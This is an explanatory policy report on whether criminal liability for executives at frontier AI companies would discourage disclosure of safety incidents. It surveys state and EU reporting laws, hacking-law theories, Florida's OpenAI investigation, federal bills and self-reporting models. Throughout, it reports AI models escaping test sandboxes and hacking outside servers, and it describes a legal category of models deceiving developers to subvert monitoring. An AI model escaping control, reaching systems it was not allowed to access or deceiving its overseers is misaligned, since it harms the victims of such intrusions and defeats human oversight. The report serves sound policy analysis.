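# Whether criminal penalties for executives discourage AI companies from disclosing safety incidents

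## What AI companies disclose, and what disclosure can cost them

When an AI model causes harm, escapes control or deceives the people running it, its developer is usually the first to know and may be the only one who knows for some time. Legislators in the United States and Europe have begun to require developers to report the most serious of these incidents. Some also want prosecutors to be able to charge executives when safety fails. These two aims may conflict, because the executive who would be charged often has a say in whether the company discloses the incident.

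Suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, gives a new model a hacking exercise on a computer that should have no internet access. Overnight, the model gets online through a security hole, breaks into another firm's server and copies some files. An engineer sees this in the logs the next morning and stops the run. Nobody has been harmed, and the other firm hasn't noticed. This scenario is plausible. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November 18 press release from the Governor of California, cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

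The company could tell the other firm, which could then fix the vulnerability and check what the model took, but might also sue. It could tell a regulator, who may fine it, or the police, who may ask whether anyone at the company has committed a crime. It could warn rival developers, who could then check their own models but would also learn about a competitor's weakness. A public statement would reach all of these people at once, along with customers who may leave and legislators who may decide that the industry needs stricter rules. Staying silent does the company no immediate harm, but will harm it later if the other firm traces the intrusion itself or the engineer talks to a journalist.

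### What the law already compels

Three American states have passed laws that require frontier developers to report some incidents. California was first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It took effect in 2026 (Governor of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite much of it to match California's wording (Route Fifty, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*, 2025). The rewrite also delayed enforcement until January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois followed with SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). That law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers have until 2028 to publish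 a safety framework and hire an auditor (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). As of early December 2026, only California's law applies to developers.

All three laws turn on the term "critical safety incident", and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes their definitions as nearly identical. The wording is in fact the same, clause for clause, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the California statute, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. An incident qualifies if any of these things happens:

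- somebody without authority gets at, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model), and death or bodily injury results;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes to pass and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside any test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

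A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Both statutes define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations.

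The states' reporting deadlines differ more than their definitions of an incident. A developer in California has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and that period can start sooner, because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California and Illinois give the developer 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority.

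In California, a large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, under a clause quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff. New York and Illinois set the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York originally planned maximums of $10 million and $30 million. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must file the same report, but the penalty clauses in California and Illinois name only large ones.

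Both of those states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so a journalist or competitor cannot obtain one through a records request. Officials can still share a report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing risks to such things as trade secrets and security. In Illinois, the developer must send its report to both the emergency agency and the attorney general, who is the only official who can sue for the Act's penalties. A developer that reports late therefore gives the attorney general evidence of the delay. The Illinois Act offers no immunity, and it preserves all rights and remedies under other laws.

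European duties reach further. The EU AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, obliges developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and a Code of Practice spells out how a company can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the part of the Code on safety and security. Meta declined and has to show compliance by other means. Kodama and Chen list the Code's deadlines:

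- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of model weights;
- ten for a death;
- fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

According to an account written in January 2026, the European Commission would begin enforcement in August 2026. The Act's threshold for these safety duties is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

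Europe's Code also requires far more detail about each incident. A report in California or Illinois must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A report under the Code must cover the chain of events, the harm, the model's role, the root cause, and the corrective measures. The company must then provide updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, submit a final report within 60 days after that, and keep records for at least five years. This contrast supports the criticism in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) that the state laws require a report but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the developer must keep.

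### What the law leaves to the company

The hacking exercise does not seem to meet California's definition. The clause on stolen weights does not apply, because the model copied another firm's files and not anybody's weights. The developer did lose control of the model, but the clause on loss of control requires a death or an injury. The break-in was arguably a cyberattack with no human oversight, but copying a few files did nowhere near a billion dollars of damage, and it would be a stretch to call the copying harm from a catastrophic risk.

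The remaining possible ground for reporting is deception. If the model hid its tracks from the engineers, the company's own lawyer would have to decide whether a hacking exercise counts as a test designed to elicit that behavior, and whether the episode demonstrates "materially increased" catastrophic risk. A careful lawyer could decide either way. The European Code comes closer to covering the incident because a cybersecurity breach can be reportable there even if nobody is injured, but someone would still have to judge whether this breach was serious.

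State reporting rules leave out many other incidents. Companies in Europe have five days to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, but California's clause on weights applies only if the theft causes death or injury. Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, mostly fall outside the state definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a draft federal bill, says the draft would drop the requirement of actual harm.

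A dangerous capability that nobody has yet used is not an incident, but California's other disclosure rules cover some of these capabilities. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company may therefore break the law by denying an event that it had no legal duty to disclose.

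The narrowness was partly deliberate. California's legislators wrote in their findings that they wanted to alert officials to serious risks from the most advanced systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends the general approach of all three states. He argues that mandated transparency is the right place to begin because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This is a fair defense of asking for information before imposing technical standards, but it does less to justify asking for so little information about incidents.

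A hack involving OpenAI fell outside SB 53, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had by then asked the state to amend the law and expand its safeguards, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). In November 2026, the Governor of California published recommendations that include wider incident reporting and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. These are still proposals, and the law's narrow definition has not changed.

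Voluntary disclosure means telling an authority, a victim or the public about an incident or a capability when no law requires it, or in more detail than the law requires. A developer that files a three-line report with California on the fifteenth day has complied. Any further explanation of how the model got out, what the engineers missed and which warnings they overlooked is voluntary. Other developers could learn from those details, but the same details would interest a prosecutor most.

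In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic had committed to notifying the US government if a model needed protections stronger than the second level of its safety scale. Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with the authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Both commitments concern what a model can do, and neither would clearly cover a break-in that has already happened. OpenAI told the institute about its incident response plans, including the ability to withdraw a faulty model worldwide, but a company can carry out such a plan without telling anybody why.

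OpenAI and Anthropic regularly published reports on misuse, describing the hackers and propagandists they had caught using their models. These voluntary disclosures are useful, but they describe other people's wrongdoing. An admission that the company's own model broke into somebody's server is much harder to sign. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also agreed, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The institute found it unclear how they use the agreement.

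### Who is liable, and what can protect a person who reports

The state penalties described so far fall on the company. If a developer pays $1 million for a late report, its shareholders bear the loss. Individual liability punishes a person, such as a safety chief imprisoned for hiding an incident, and criminal bills aimed at executives would add to it. Because a company cannot serve a prison sentence for an employee, a frank report might be the company's best option even if it is the worst one for its chief executive.

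A government that wants reports can offer protection in return. The terms for such protection sound alike but give quite different things.

- Privilege keeps a document or communication out of legal proceedings. A client can refuse to show a court her lawyer's letter of advice, though her opponent may still prove the underlying facts in other ways.
- Immunity protects a person from being penalized for the reported conduct. In many American states, prosecutors cannot charge somebody who calls an ambulance for a friend's overdose with possessing the drugs.
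- Use immunity stops prosecutors from using a report as evidence against the person who made it, but leaves them free to bring a case on other evidence. A witness who testifies under such a grant may still stand trial if investigators have built their case independently.
- Leniency is a promise of reduced or no punishment to a wrongdoer who reports the wrong and cooperates. The first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess may go free while the others pay.
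- A safe harbor shields a party from specified legal consequences if it meets stated conditions. US copyright law, for instance, spares a website from damages over its users' piracy if, among other things, it removes the material promptly once the owner complains.

For the developer whose model got out, privilege might keep the lawyers' own review of the incident out of court, but anyone with a subpoena could still get the server logs. Use immunity would bar a prosecutor from reading the company's report to a jury. Its value would depend on whether the prosecutor could use the report to find the logs, which some grants of use immunity forbid and weaker ones allow. Full immunity would remove the threat of punishment for the escape, along with any deterrent effect that threat had on careless testing. To get leniency, the company would have to admit to a wrong, which is awkward when nobody is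 sure it committed one. A safe harbor could be narrow or generous, depending on conditions such as reporting within 72 hours and warning the other firm.

California and Illinois already exempt safety incident reports from public-records requests, so journalists cannot obtain them that way. The exemption does not stop prosecutors from using the reports.

### Two rival hypotheses

One hypothesis is that the threat of prosecution has what lawyers call a chilling effect, in which fear of legal consequences reduces reporting, record-keeping or investigation. Under this hypothesis, an executive who would otherwise have called the regulator the morning after a safety incident calls a criminal lawyer first. The lawyer points out that any report would be a signed account of what the executive knew and when. The executive then never calls the regulator, the engineers stop writing things down, and the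 internal inquiry ends early.

Under the rival hypothesis, the threat of prosecution makes silence too risky. If the only threat were a civil penalty, the executive would keep quiet, because the penalty is affordable and discovery is unlikely. The possibility of prison makes the same executive consider who might reveal the incident. The other firm may find the intrusion, or the engineer may go to the attorney general. Both California and Illinois forbid a developer to retaliate against risk staff who disclose what they reasonably believe is a breach of the reporting law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the incident seems likely to come out anyway, the executive is better off disclosing it first.

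Both accounts are plausible, and they could be true of different executives or different incidents, in which case the dispute is over which effect is larger. A penalty's effect may depend a good deal on whether the crime is the safety failure itself or hiding it. Counting reports before and after a new criminal penalty provides only limited evidence, because nobody knows how many incidents companies kept to themselves. A drop in reports could mean that people are disclosing less or that they have become more careful, and a rise could mean more candor or more accidents.

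## Criminal liability that AI executives face or may face

American criminal law is poorly suited to AI safety incidents. Breaking into another firm's server is a crime when a person does it, but when a model does it against its developer's instructions, a prosecutor has to find a person with a guilty mind, and there may not be one. Lawyers have suggested that the main federal hacking law could apply anyway. Florida's attorney general is trying a different approach, and members of Congress have proposed new crimes written for AI developers. These approaches would have quite different effects on an executive's decision whether to report an incident.

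### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

In *AI Gone Rogue*, three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr considered whether the hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), covers a developer whose model breaks into somebody's system (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). They wrote it in August 2026, weeks after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

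Most offenses under the Act require intent. It is a crime to access a computer intentionally without authorization and obtain information, to do so in order to defraud someone, or to send code meant to cause damage. An engineer who starts a hacking test in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, normally intends none of this. No court has decided how to assess intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

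Cohen and colleagues therefore turn to section 1030(a)(5)(B), which applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. A first conviction can bring up to five years in prison. OpenAI had set highly capable models to exploit vulnerabilities, with safeguards deliberately reduced and one restricted link to the outside world. A prosecutor could call that reckless disregard of a known risk. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would be harder to prosecute. It blamed similar intrusions on a misconfiguration that left test environments online, which looks more like carelessness than recklessness.

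This argument covers only part of what a prosecutor must prove, because recklessness is enough for the damage but the access must be intentional. A manager who approved reduced safeguards may have been reckless about the risk that the model would break in somewhere, without intending a break-in. A defense lawyer would probably raise this distinction first.

The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite do not solve the problem. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a graduate student whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers. A defendant can therefore be guilty of the damage an autonomous program does after he releases it, even if he gave it no further direction and intended no harm. But Morris wrote his program to get into computers he had no permission to use, whereas an AI developer who tells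 a model to attack only the test machines is not seeking unauthorized access. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case, a remote software update unintentionally damaged a car's system, but Porsche had sent the update intentionally.

The theory would work better against an executive who learns that a model is getting into other people's systems and lets the run continue, because it is then much easier to argue that the access is intentional. A candid incident report would be useful evidence for prosecutors, and the Act gives no credit for self-reporting.

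On June 2, 2026, President Trump also directed the attorney general, in section 4 of Executive Order 14409, to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization." Cohen and colleagues conclude that companies testing AI agents with reduced safeguards may now face criminal exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. That seems overstated, because the order changes the Justice Department's priorities, and only Congress can change the elements of a federal crime. The wording also fits a hacker who uses AI as a tool better than a company whose model acted against its instructions. Still, the order makes an investigation more likely, and an executive has reason to fear one even if it ends without charges.

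Ballard Spahr advises companies to record the risk assessment, the containment measures and the names of the people who approved the decision before testing a model with reduced safeguards, because they can use a documented analysis to answer a charge of recklessness. This is some evidence against the idea that criminal exposure makes companies stop keeping records. But the advice covers only records made before a test, and Cohen and colleagues don't say whether companies should disclose an intrusion afterwards.

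### Executives who did not know

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court can convict an executive of certain offenses that employees committed, even if the executive took no part in them and knew nothing about them. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), which concerned the head of a company that shipped adulterated and misbranded drugs. The Court reaffirmed it in *United States v. Park* (1975), where the defendant ran a supermarket chain with rats in a warehouse. Liability depended on whether the officer had the authority to prevent or correct the violation. Darryl Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser who researches liability for advanced AI at ERA Cambridge, points out in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026) that an officer could still escape conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent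 the violation.

Prosecutors can apply this doctrine to AI only where a legislature has created an offense that requires no guilty mind, as Congress did for food and drugs. The CFAA requires intent, so the doctrine would not fill the gap in the hacking theory. The incident-reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois carry civil penalties. Slabe says the Supreme Court has largely limited criminal liability without fault to regulatory offenses with modest penalties, and presumes that fault is required where the punishment and stigma are severe. Park was fined $250. Congress could make releasing a model without a required audit a no-fault offense, but a long prison sentence would invite a legal challenge.

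Because ignorance is no defense to such an offense, an executive would gain nothing by discouraging staff from passing on bad news, and would lose the chance to fix problems early. But the executive would have much less incentive to tell a regulator about a violation that had already happened, because the report would prove the violation and the prosecutor would then need to show little more than the executive's authority over the matter.

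### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting that had killed two people at Florida State University a year earlier. The accused gunman had consulted ChatGPT about which gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busy, according to NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). Uthmeier said prosecutors had told him they would charge a person with murder for giving those answers. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office relied on the state's aiding and abetting law, under which anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it.

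The difficulty is again intent, because aiding a crime ordinarily means intending to help somebody commit it, and nothing made public suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew what this user was planning. Uthmeier acknowledged that he was not certain the company was criminally liable, but said his office would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". The phrase "should have done" describes negligence, which would not normally be enough for aiding a murder. The office's subpoena demanded charts naming OpenAI's executives, directors and senior managers on three dates, along with policies on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police.

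OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers available across the internet and had not encouraged anything illegal. It also said it had contacted the police after the shooting to share information about the suspect's account. That disclosure did not prevent a criminal investigation, though the police might well have found the chats anyway. OpenAI also faces a lawsuit from the family of a wounded victim in a case where it decided not to alert the police. According to NPR, staff had been alarmed enough by a user's posts to consider doing so. Months later, in February 2026, the user allegedly carried out an attack in British Columbia that killed eight people.

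Later in April, Florida expanded its investigation to include the murders of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, after officials learned that the main suspect had used ChatGPT, Perry reported in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). In June, the Florida Attorney General's Office announced a civil suit while the criminal investigation continued. The suit names OpenAI's chief executive personally, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). A federal judge has since sent it back to state court for lack of jurisdiction, Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

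The criminal investigation was still open in September, and CBS News reported no charges in *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. At an event that month, Uthmeier said his office was examining how much executives knew, and conceded that you "can't lock up a company behind bars". Yet the criminal penalties he proposed there would fall on companies. They include heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and a possible suspension of business in the state. Nobody had drafted the bill yet, and legislators could not consider it before March without a special session.

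Executives may learn more about the risks of disclosing incidents from the civil case. On September 28, Florida asked the court to restrict ChatGPT immediately, citing incidents in which OpenAI's systems broke free of their constraints and hacked other organizations' servers, according to Sutton (2026) in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*. Uthmeier maintains that OpenAI "has admitted" it cannot regulate its own technology, Perry (2026) reported in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*. According to Rohrer (2026) in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, the request is part of the suit begun in June, which grew out of the investigation that Uthmeier expanded to consider criminal charges. The hacks have no obvious connection with the shooting, so an admission about one failure can evidently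 be cited in a case about another. In Florida, the same attorney general oversees both the civil case and the criminal one.

Other states have used civil powers in response to the Hugging Face hack. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI about the hack, shortly after a coalition of states wrote to the company demanding transparency. Slabe reports that Alabama acted under consumer-protection law.

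### Criminal clauses in federal bills

Several federal proposals would create crimes specific to AI development. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in December 2024, two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward the FRONTIER Act, which would set federal rules for frontier developers. Willfully violating an emergency order would be a crime, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, puts the maximum sentence at 10 years. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a far more drastic bill, whose penalties are in their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

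| | Romney bill (2024) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Sanders-Casar bill (September 2026 summary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Any individual or entity | Those bound by an emergency order | Any person or entity |
| Criminal act | Deploying a model the government has prohibited | Violating an order to suspend or restrict a model | Attempting to violate or get round the ban on superintelligence or the pause on advanced AI |
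| State of mind | Knowing | Willful | Not stated |
| Maximum prison term | 10 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Credit for self-reporting | None in the penalties section | None in the summary | None in the summary |

An order under the FRONTIER Act could bind an executive. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, extends an order to the developer, its affiliates and any other person who knows of the order and acts together with them. A chief executive who received the order and told engineers to keep the model running would seem to be bound by it.

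The Romney bill and the FRONTIER Act both punish defiance of a government decision, so they do little to discourage disclosure. Reporting an incident would not be confessing to the crime, because the crime can occur only after officials have intervened. A report could still prompt them to intervene. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary view that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. A suspension would cost the developer a lot of money, but the Secretary would normally have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem first.

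The Romney bill was even narrower, because it defined deployment as giving people access to a model outside the developer's custody. A model that escaped from an internal test would not have counted as deployed. Developers would have had to evaluate their models before release and submit the findings. A frank evaluation could therefore have kept a company from releasing its model, but it would not have exposed anybody to prison.

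The Sanders-Casar bill is much harder to reconcile with disclosure, because developing the forbidden system would itself be a crime. The summary defines artificial superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity also counts. If a company tests a new model and finds that it meets this definition, the result is potential evidence of a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The company could also face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

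The effect on disclosure would depend largely on wording that the sponsors had not published when they announced the bill, according to Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If the law punished only knowing violations, a company that broke the ban by accident would be protected, at least until its own tests revealed the violation. A grace period for reporting the system and shutting it down would offer more protection. The bill would also create a federal agency to monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. If that monitoring worked, the government would rely less on companies to come forward, but a new agency would probably need their help for years.

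In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office justified this bill partly by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged losing control of AI systems that then hacked other companies.

Other measures rely on civil penalties. The FRONTIER Act sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for developers that fail to report incidents or undergo audits. A developer that hid an incident would face a fine, while one that willfully ignored an emergency order could be prosecuted. A House bill to require a "kill switch" would impose fines of up to $2 million a day for violations and up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office.

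The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for harm, however careful they had been. Victims could sue within six years of discovering an injury, so a company could not avoid lawsuits by keeping quiet until the deadline passed. A Senate draft from the Office of Sen. Blackburn does list criminal prohibitions, but in a part on AI companions and minors.

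### An offense for companies

Slabe wants a criminal offense that applies to the company and does not depend on finding a guilty employee. He argues that a person who did what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face would have committed several crimes. But an AI is not a legal person, and American law convicts companies through the acts and guilty minds of their human employees, so he concludes that no existing offense squarely fits. He is probably closer to the truth than Cohen and colleagues, because the CFAA requires intentional access.

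One way to close the gap would be to treat an AI as an employee, so that its conduct counts as the firm's. Mihailis Diamantis has developed this idea, which Slabe calls elegant but rejects because the quality of a company's safeguards would not affect its guilt. Prosecutors would also need to infer a state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, which may be difficult and expensive to prove.

His alternative adapts a 2023 British law under which a large organization commits an offense if somebody associated with it commits fraud for its benefit. The organization can avoid conviction by proving that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. For AI, the prosecution would first have to prove that the defendant developed and deployed a system whose conduct caused harm above a threshold set by the legislature. Deployment would include internal use, so an escape from a test could qualify.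 The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

Slabe cites as an American precedent the law that makes it a crime for a bank to willfully fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program. That law was central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024. He expects few convictions and says the purpose is to change how companies behave. A court could also put a convicted company on probation, order it to build a compliance program, or have a model withdrawn.

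Criminal liability could encourage or discourage disclosure. A company that has to prove its precautions has a good reason to document them. But a report that its model caused serious harm would give prosecutors most of what they need. The defense would depend on what the company did before the harm, so prompt disclosure afterwards would not count unless legislators made it part of the defense.

Slabe does not discuss whether the offense he proposes would discourage disclosure. This is surprising, because he complains that after the Hugging Face hack the public had to rely on "a voluntary blog post, a commercial partnership, and a self-audit", and the offense might make the next company less willing to provide them. His claim that a responsible lab would have little to worry about is too optimistic while nobody has settled which precautions are reasonable for a new kind of model. A careful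 company might not find out whether it had done enough until the end of its trial.

### The case for punishing executives

The best argument for penalizing executives as well as companies is that companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business. An executive who skips a month of safety testing may gain a good deal from launching before a rival, and the $1 million that the state laws allow for a first violation would be negligible to a large developer. A prison sentence would fall on the executive alone. Severe sentences also have a precedent in Australia, where Slabe, as an adviser, led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offenses. Officers there faced up to 25 years in prison if negligence caused a worker's death.

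This argument is strong against small fines but weaker against large ones. The kill-switch bill covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $20 million a day. At the maximum fine, the smallest covered company would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. Legislators who think companies are ignoring fines could raise the fines before turning to prison sentences.

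It can also be hard to identify the right person to punish. At a large developer, one engineer may configure the sandbox, another may reduce the safeguards, and a manager may approve the test without understanding either change. Slabe notes that Britain, Australia and Canada have been adapting their laws to judge organizations as a whole as companies have grown larger and more decentralized. If prosecutors insist on charging an individual, the easiest target may be whoever signed the risk assessment. This is often a member of the safety staff, and charging them would quickly discourage their colleagues from signing such documents.

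Under strict liability, prosecutors would not have to prove what anyone knew, but courts would convict some people who had done everything right. Slabe opposes strict liability even for companies, because it would weaken the condemnation that a conviction expresses and could deter useful work. Both objections are stronger for a person facing prison.

Neither Slabe nor Sanders and Casar consider how individual liability might affect disclosure. A chief executive's personal lawyer may well advise silence until it is clear whom prosecutors are investigating, while the company's lawyer recommends telling prosecutors everything.

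## How a penalty changes the decision to disclose

The executive's lawyer and the company's lawyer can give opposite advice because disclosure exposes their clients to different losses. Economists and legal scholars have modeled such decisions since the 1990s, mostly those of polluters and dishonest employees. The models are simple, but they help explain why a harsher penalty makes some offenders more willing to come forward and others less willing.

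### When an offender will come forward

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, consider people who know exactly what they have done. Each of them can commit a harmful act that brings some private benefit. An authority checks people at random, catches an offender with probability p, and imposes a penalty s on anyone it catches. Kaplow and Shavell then add another option, which is to report the act before any check and pay a smaller penalty r. An offender who cares only about the average outcome will report if

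r ≤ p × s.

Suppose the penalty is 100 and the chance of getting caught is 30%. The average penalty for hiding is then 30, so the offender reports if the reduced penalty for reporting is 30 or less. If the authority sets it at exactly 30, the average penalty stays the same, and nobody has a new reason to commit the act. The authority also saves money because it no longer has to check the people who have confessed. Offenders who dislike risk gain too, because they face a known penalty of 30 instead of a 30% chance of 100.

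A penalty encourages disclosure only if there is one penalty for offenders who report and another for those who stay silent. The authority can make the penalty for silence as harsh as it likes, so long as reporting leaves an offender no worse off on average than hiding. Kaplow and Shavell find that if only offenders who stay silent face prison, and the threat leads all offenders to report, the government gets the deterrent without paying to imprison anyone. The federal AI proposals with criminal clauses don't have this structure, because none of them lists any credit for self-reporting.

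The discount for reporting has to be largest where detection is least likely. It has to be 70% if the chance of getting caught is 30%, and 95% if the chance is 5%. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that someone who confesses before the police have much evidence should get a large reduction, and someone who waits until the police have built a case should get a small one. By that logic, a developer that reports an intrusion nobody else has noticed deserves much better treatment than one that reports after the victim has traced the attack.

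In the model every offender reports, but in practice some do not. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that actual discounts are often too small. They add that some offenders underestimate the risk of punishment, some do not realize they have broken a rule, and some correctly judge that detection is unlikely. A frontier developer could fit any of these descriptions.

*Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) adds the benefits of cleanup to the case for self-reporting. A polluter that hides a spill pays for the cleanup only if the authorities catch it, whereas one that reports the spill can start cleaning up at once. Self-reporting therefore has value beyond the savings on enforcement. The argument applies well to the model that broke into another firm's server, because the other firm cannot close the security hole until somebody tells it about the break-in.

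### A worked example

Suppose an executive at a frontier developer learns of a safety incident that nobody outside the company has noticed. If convicted, the executive would suffer a loss L, a single number that combines prison, fines and a ruined career. If the company hides the incident, there is a 30% chance that it surfaces anyway, and then a 50% chance of conviction. The executive's expected loss from hiding it is therefore 0.3 × 0.5 × L, or 0.15L.

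In this example, disclosing an incident causes a reputational loss of 12, and a conviction causes a loss of L. Without legal protection, disclosure also brings a 20% chance of conviction, so the expected loss is 12 + 0.2L. With protection, such as a strong form of use immunity, the chance falls to 2% and the expected loss is 12 + 0.02L. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

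Disclosing an incident is riskier for executives than hiding it, even though prosecutors are more lenient with those who come forward. Once prosecutors know about an incident, they convict 20% of the executives who disclosed it and 50% of those who hid it. But they are certain to learn about a disclosed incident and have only a 30% chance of learning about a hidden one, so the overall risk of conviction is 20% for disclosing and 15% for hiding.

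| Loss from conviction (L) | Cost of hiding | Cost of disclosing without protection | Cost of disclosing with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.5 | 22 | 13 |
| 200 | 30 | 52 | 16 |

Without protection, the executive never discloses, and a harsher penalty increases the advantage of hiding, from 14.5 when L is 50 to 22 when L is 200. With protection, the executive hides when L is 50 but discloses when L is 200. The executive starts to disclose at an L of about 92, above which the difference in conviction risk multiplied by the penalty (0.13L) exceeds the 12 in lost reputation.

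A longer prison sentence gives an executive more reason to choose whichever option, hiding an incident or disclosing it, carries the lower risk of conviction. Which option that is depends on how likely a hidden incident is to be detected and how much legal protection an executive gets for disclosing.

This is easy to miss, because severity and detection are often interchangeable when the aim is to deter the original wrong. A 10% chance of losing 300 is as bad on average as a 30% chance of losing 100, so a government with few inspectors can raise the penalty instead of hiring more. It cannot do the same to get disclosures if the person who confesses faces the same penalty. Changing the chance that a hidden incident surfaces, and leaving everything else alone, gives these results:

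| Chance that a hidden incident surfaces | Cost of hiding | Executive discloses without protection if | Executive discloses with protection if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05L | never | L is above 400 |
| 30% | 0.15L | never | L is above about 92 |
| 60% | 0.30L | L is above 120 | L is above about 43 |
| 90% | 0.45L | L is above 48 | L is above about 28 |

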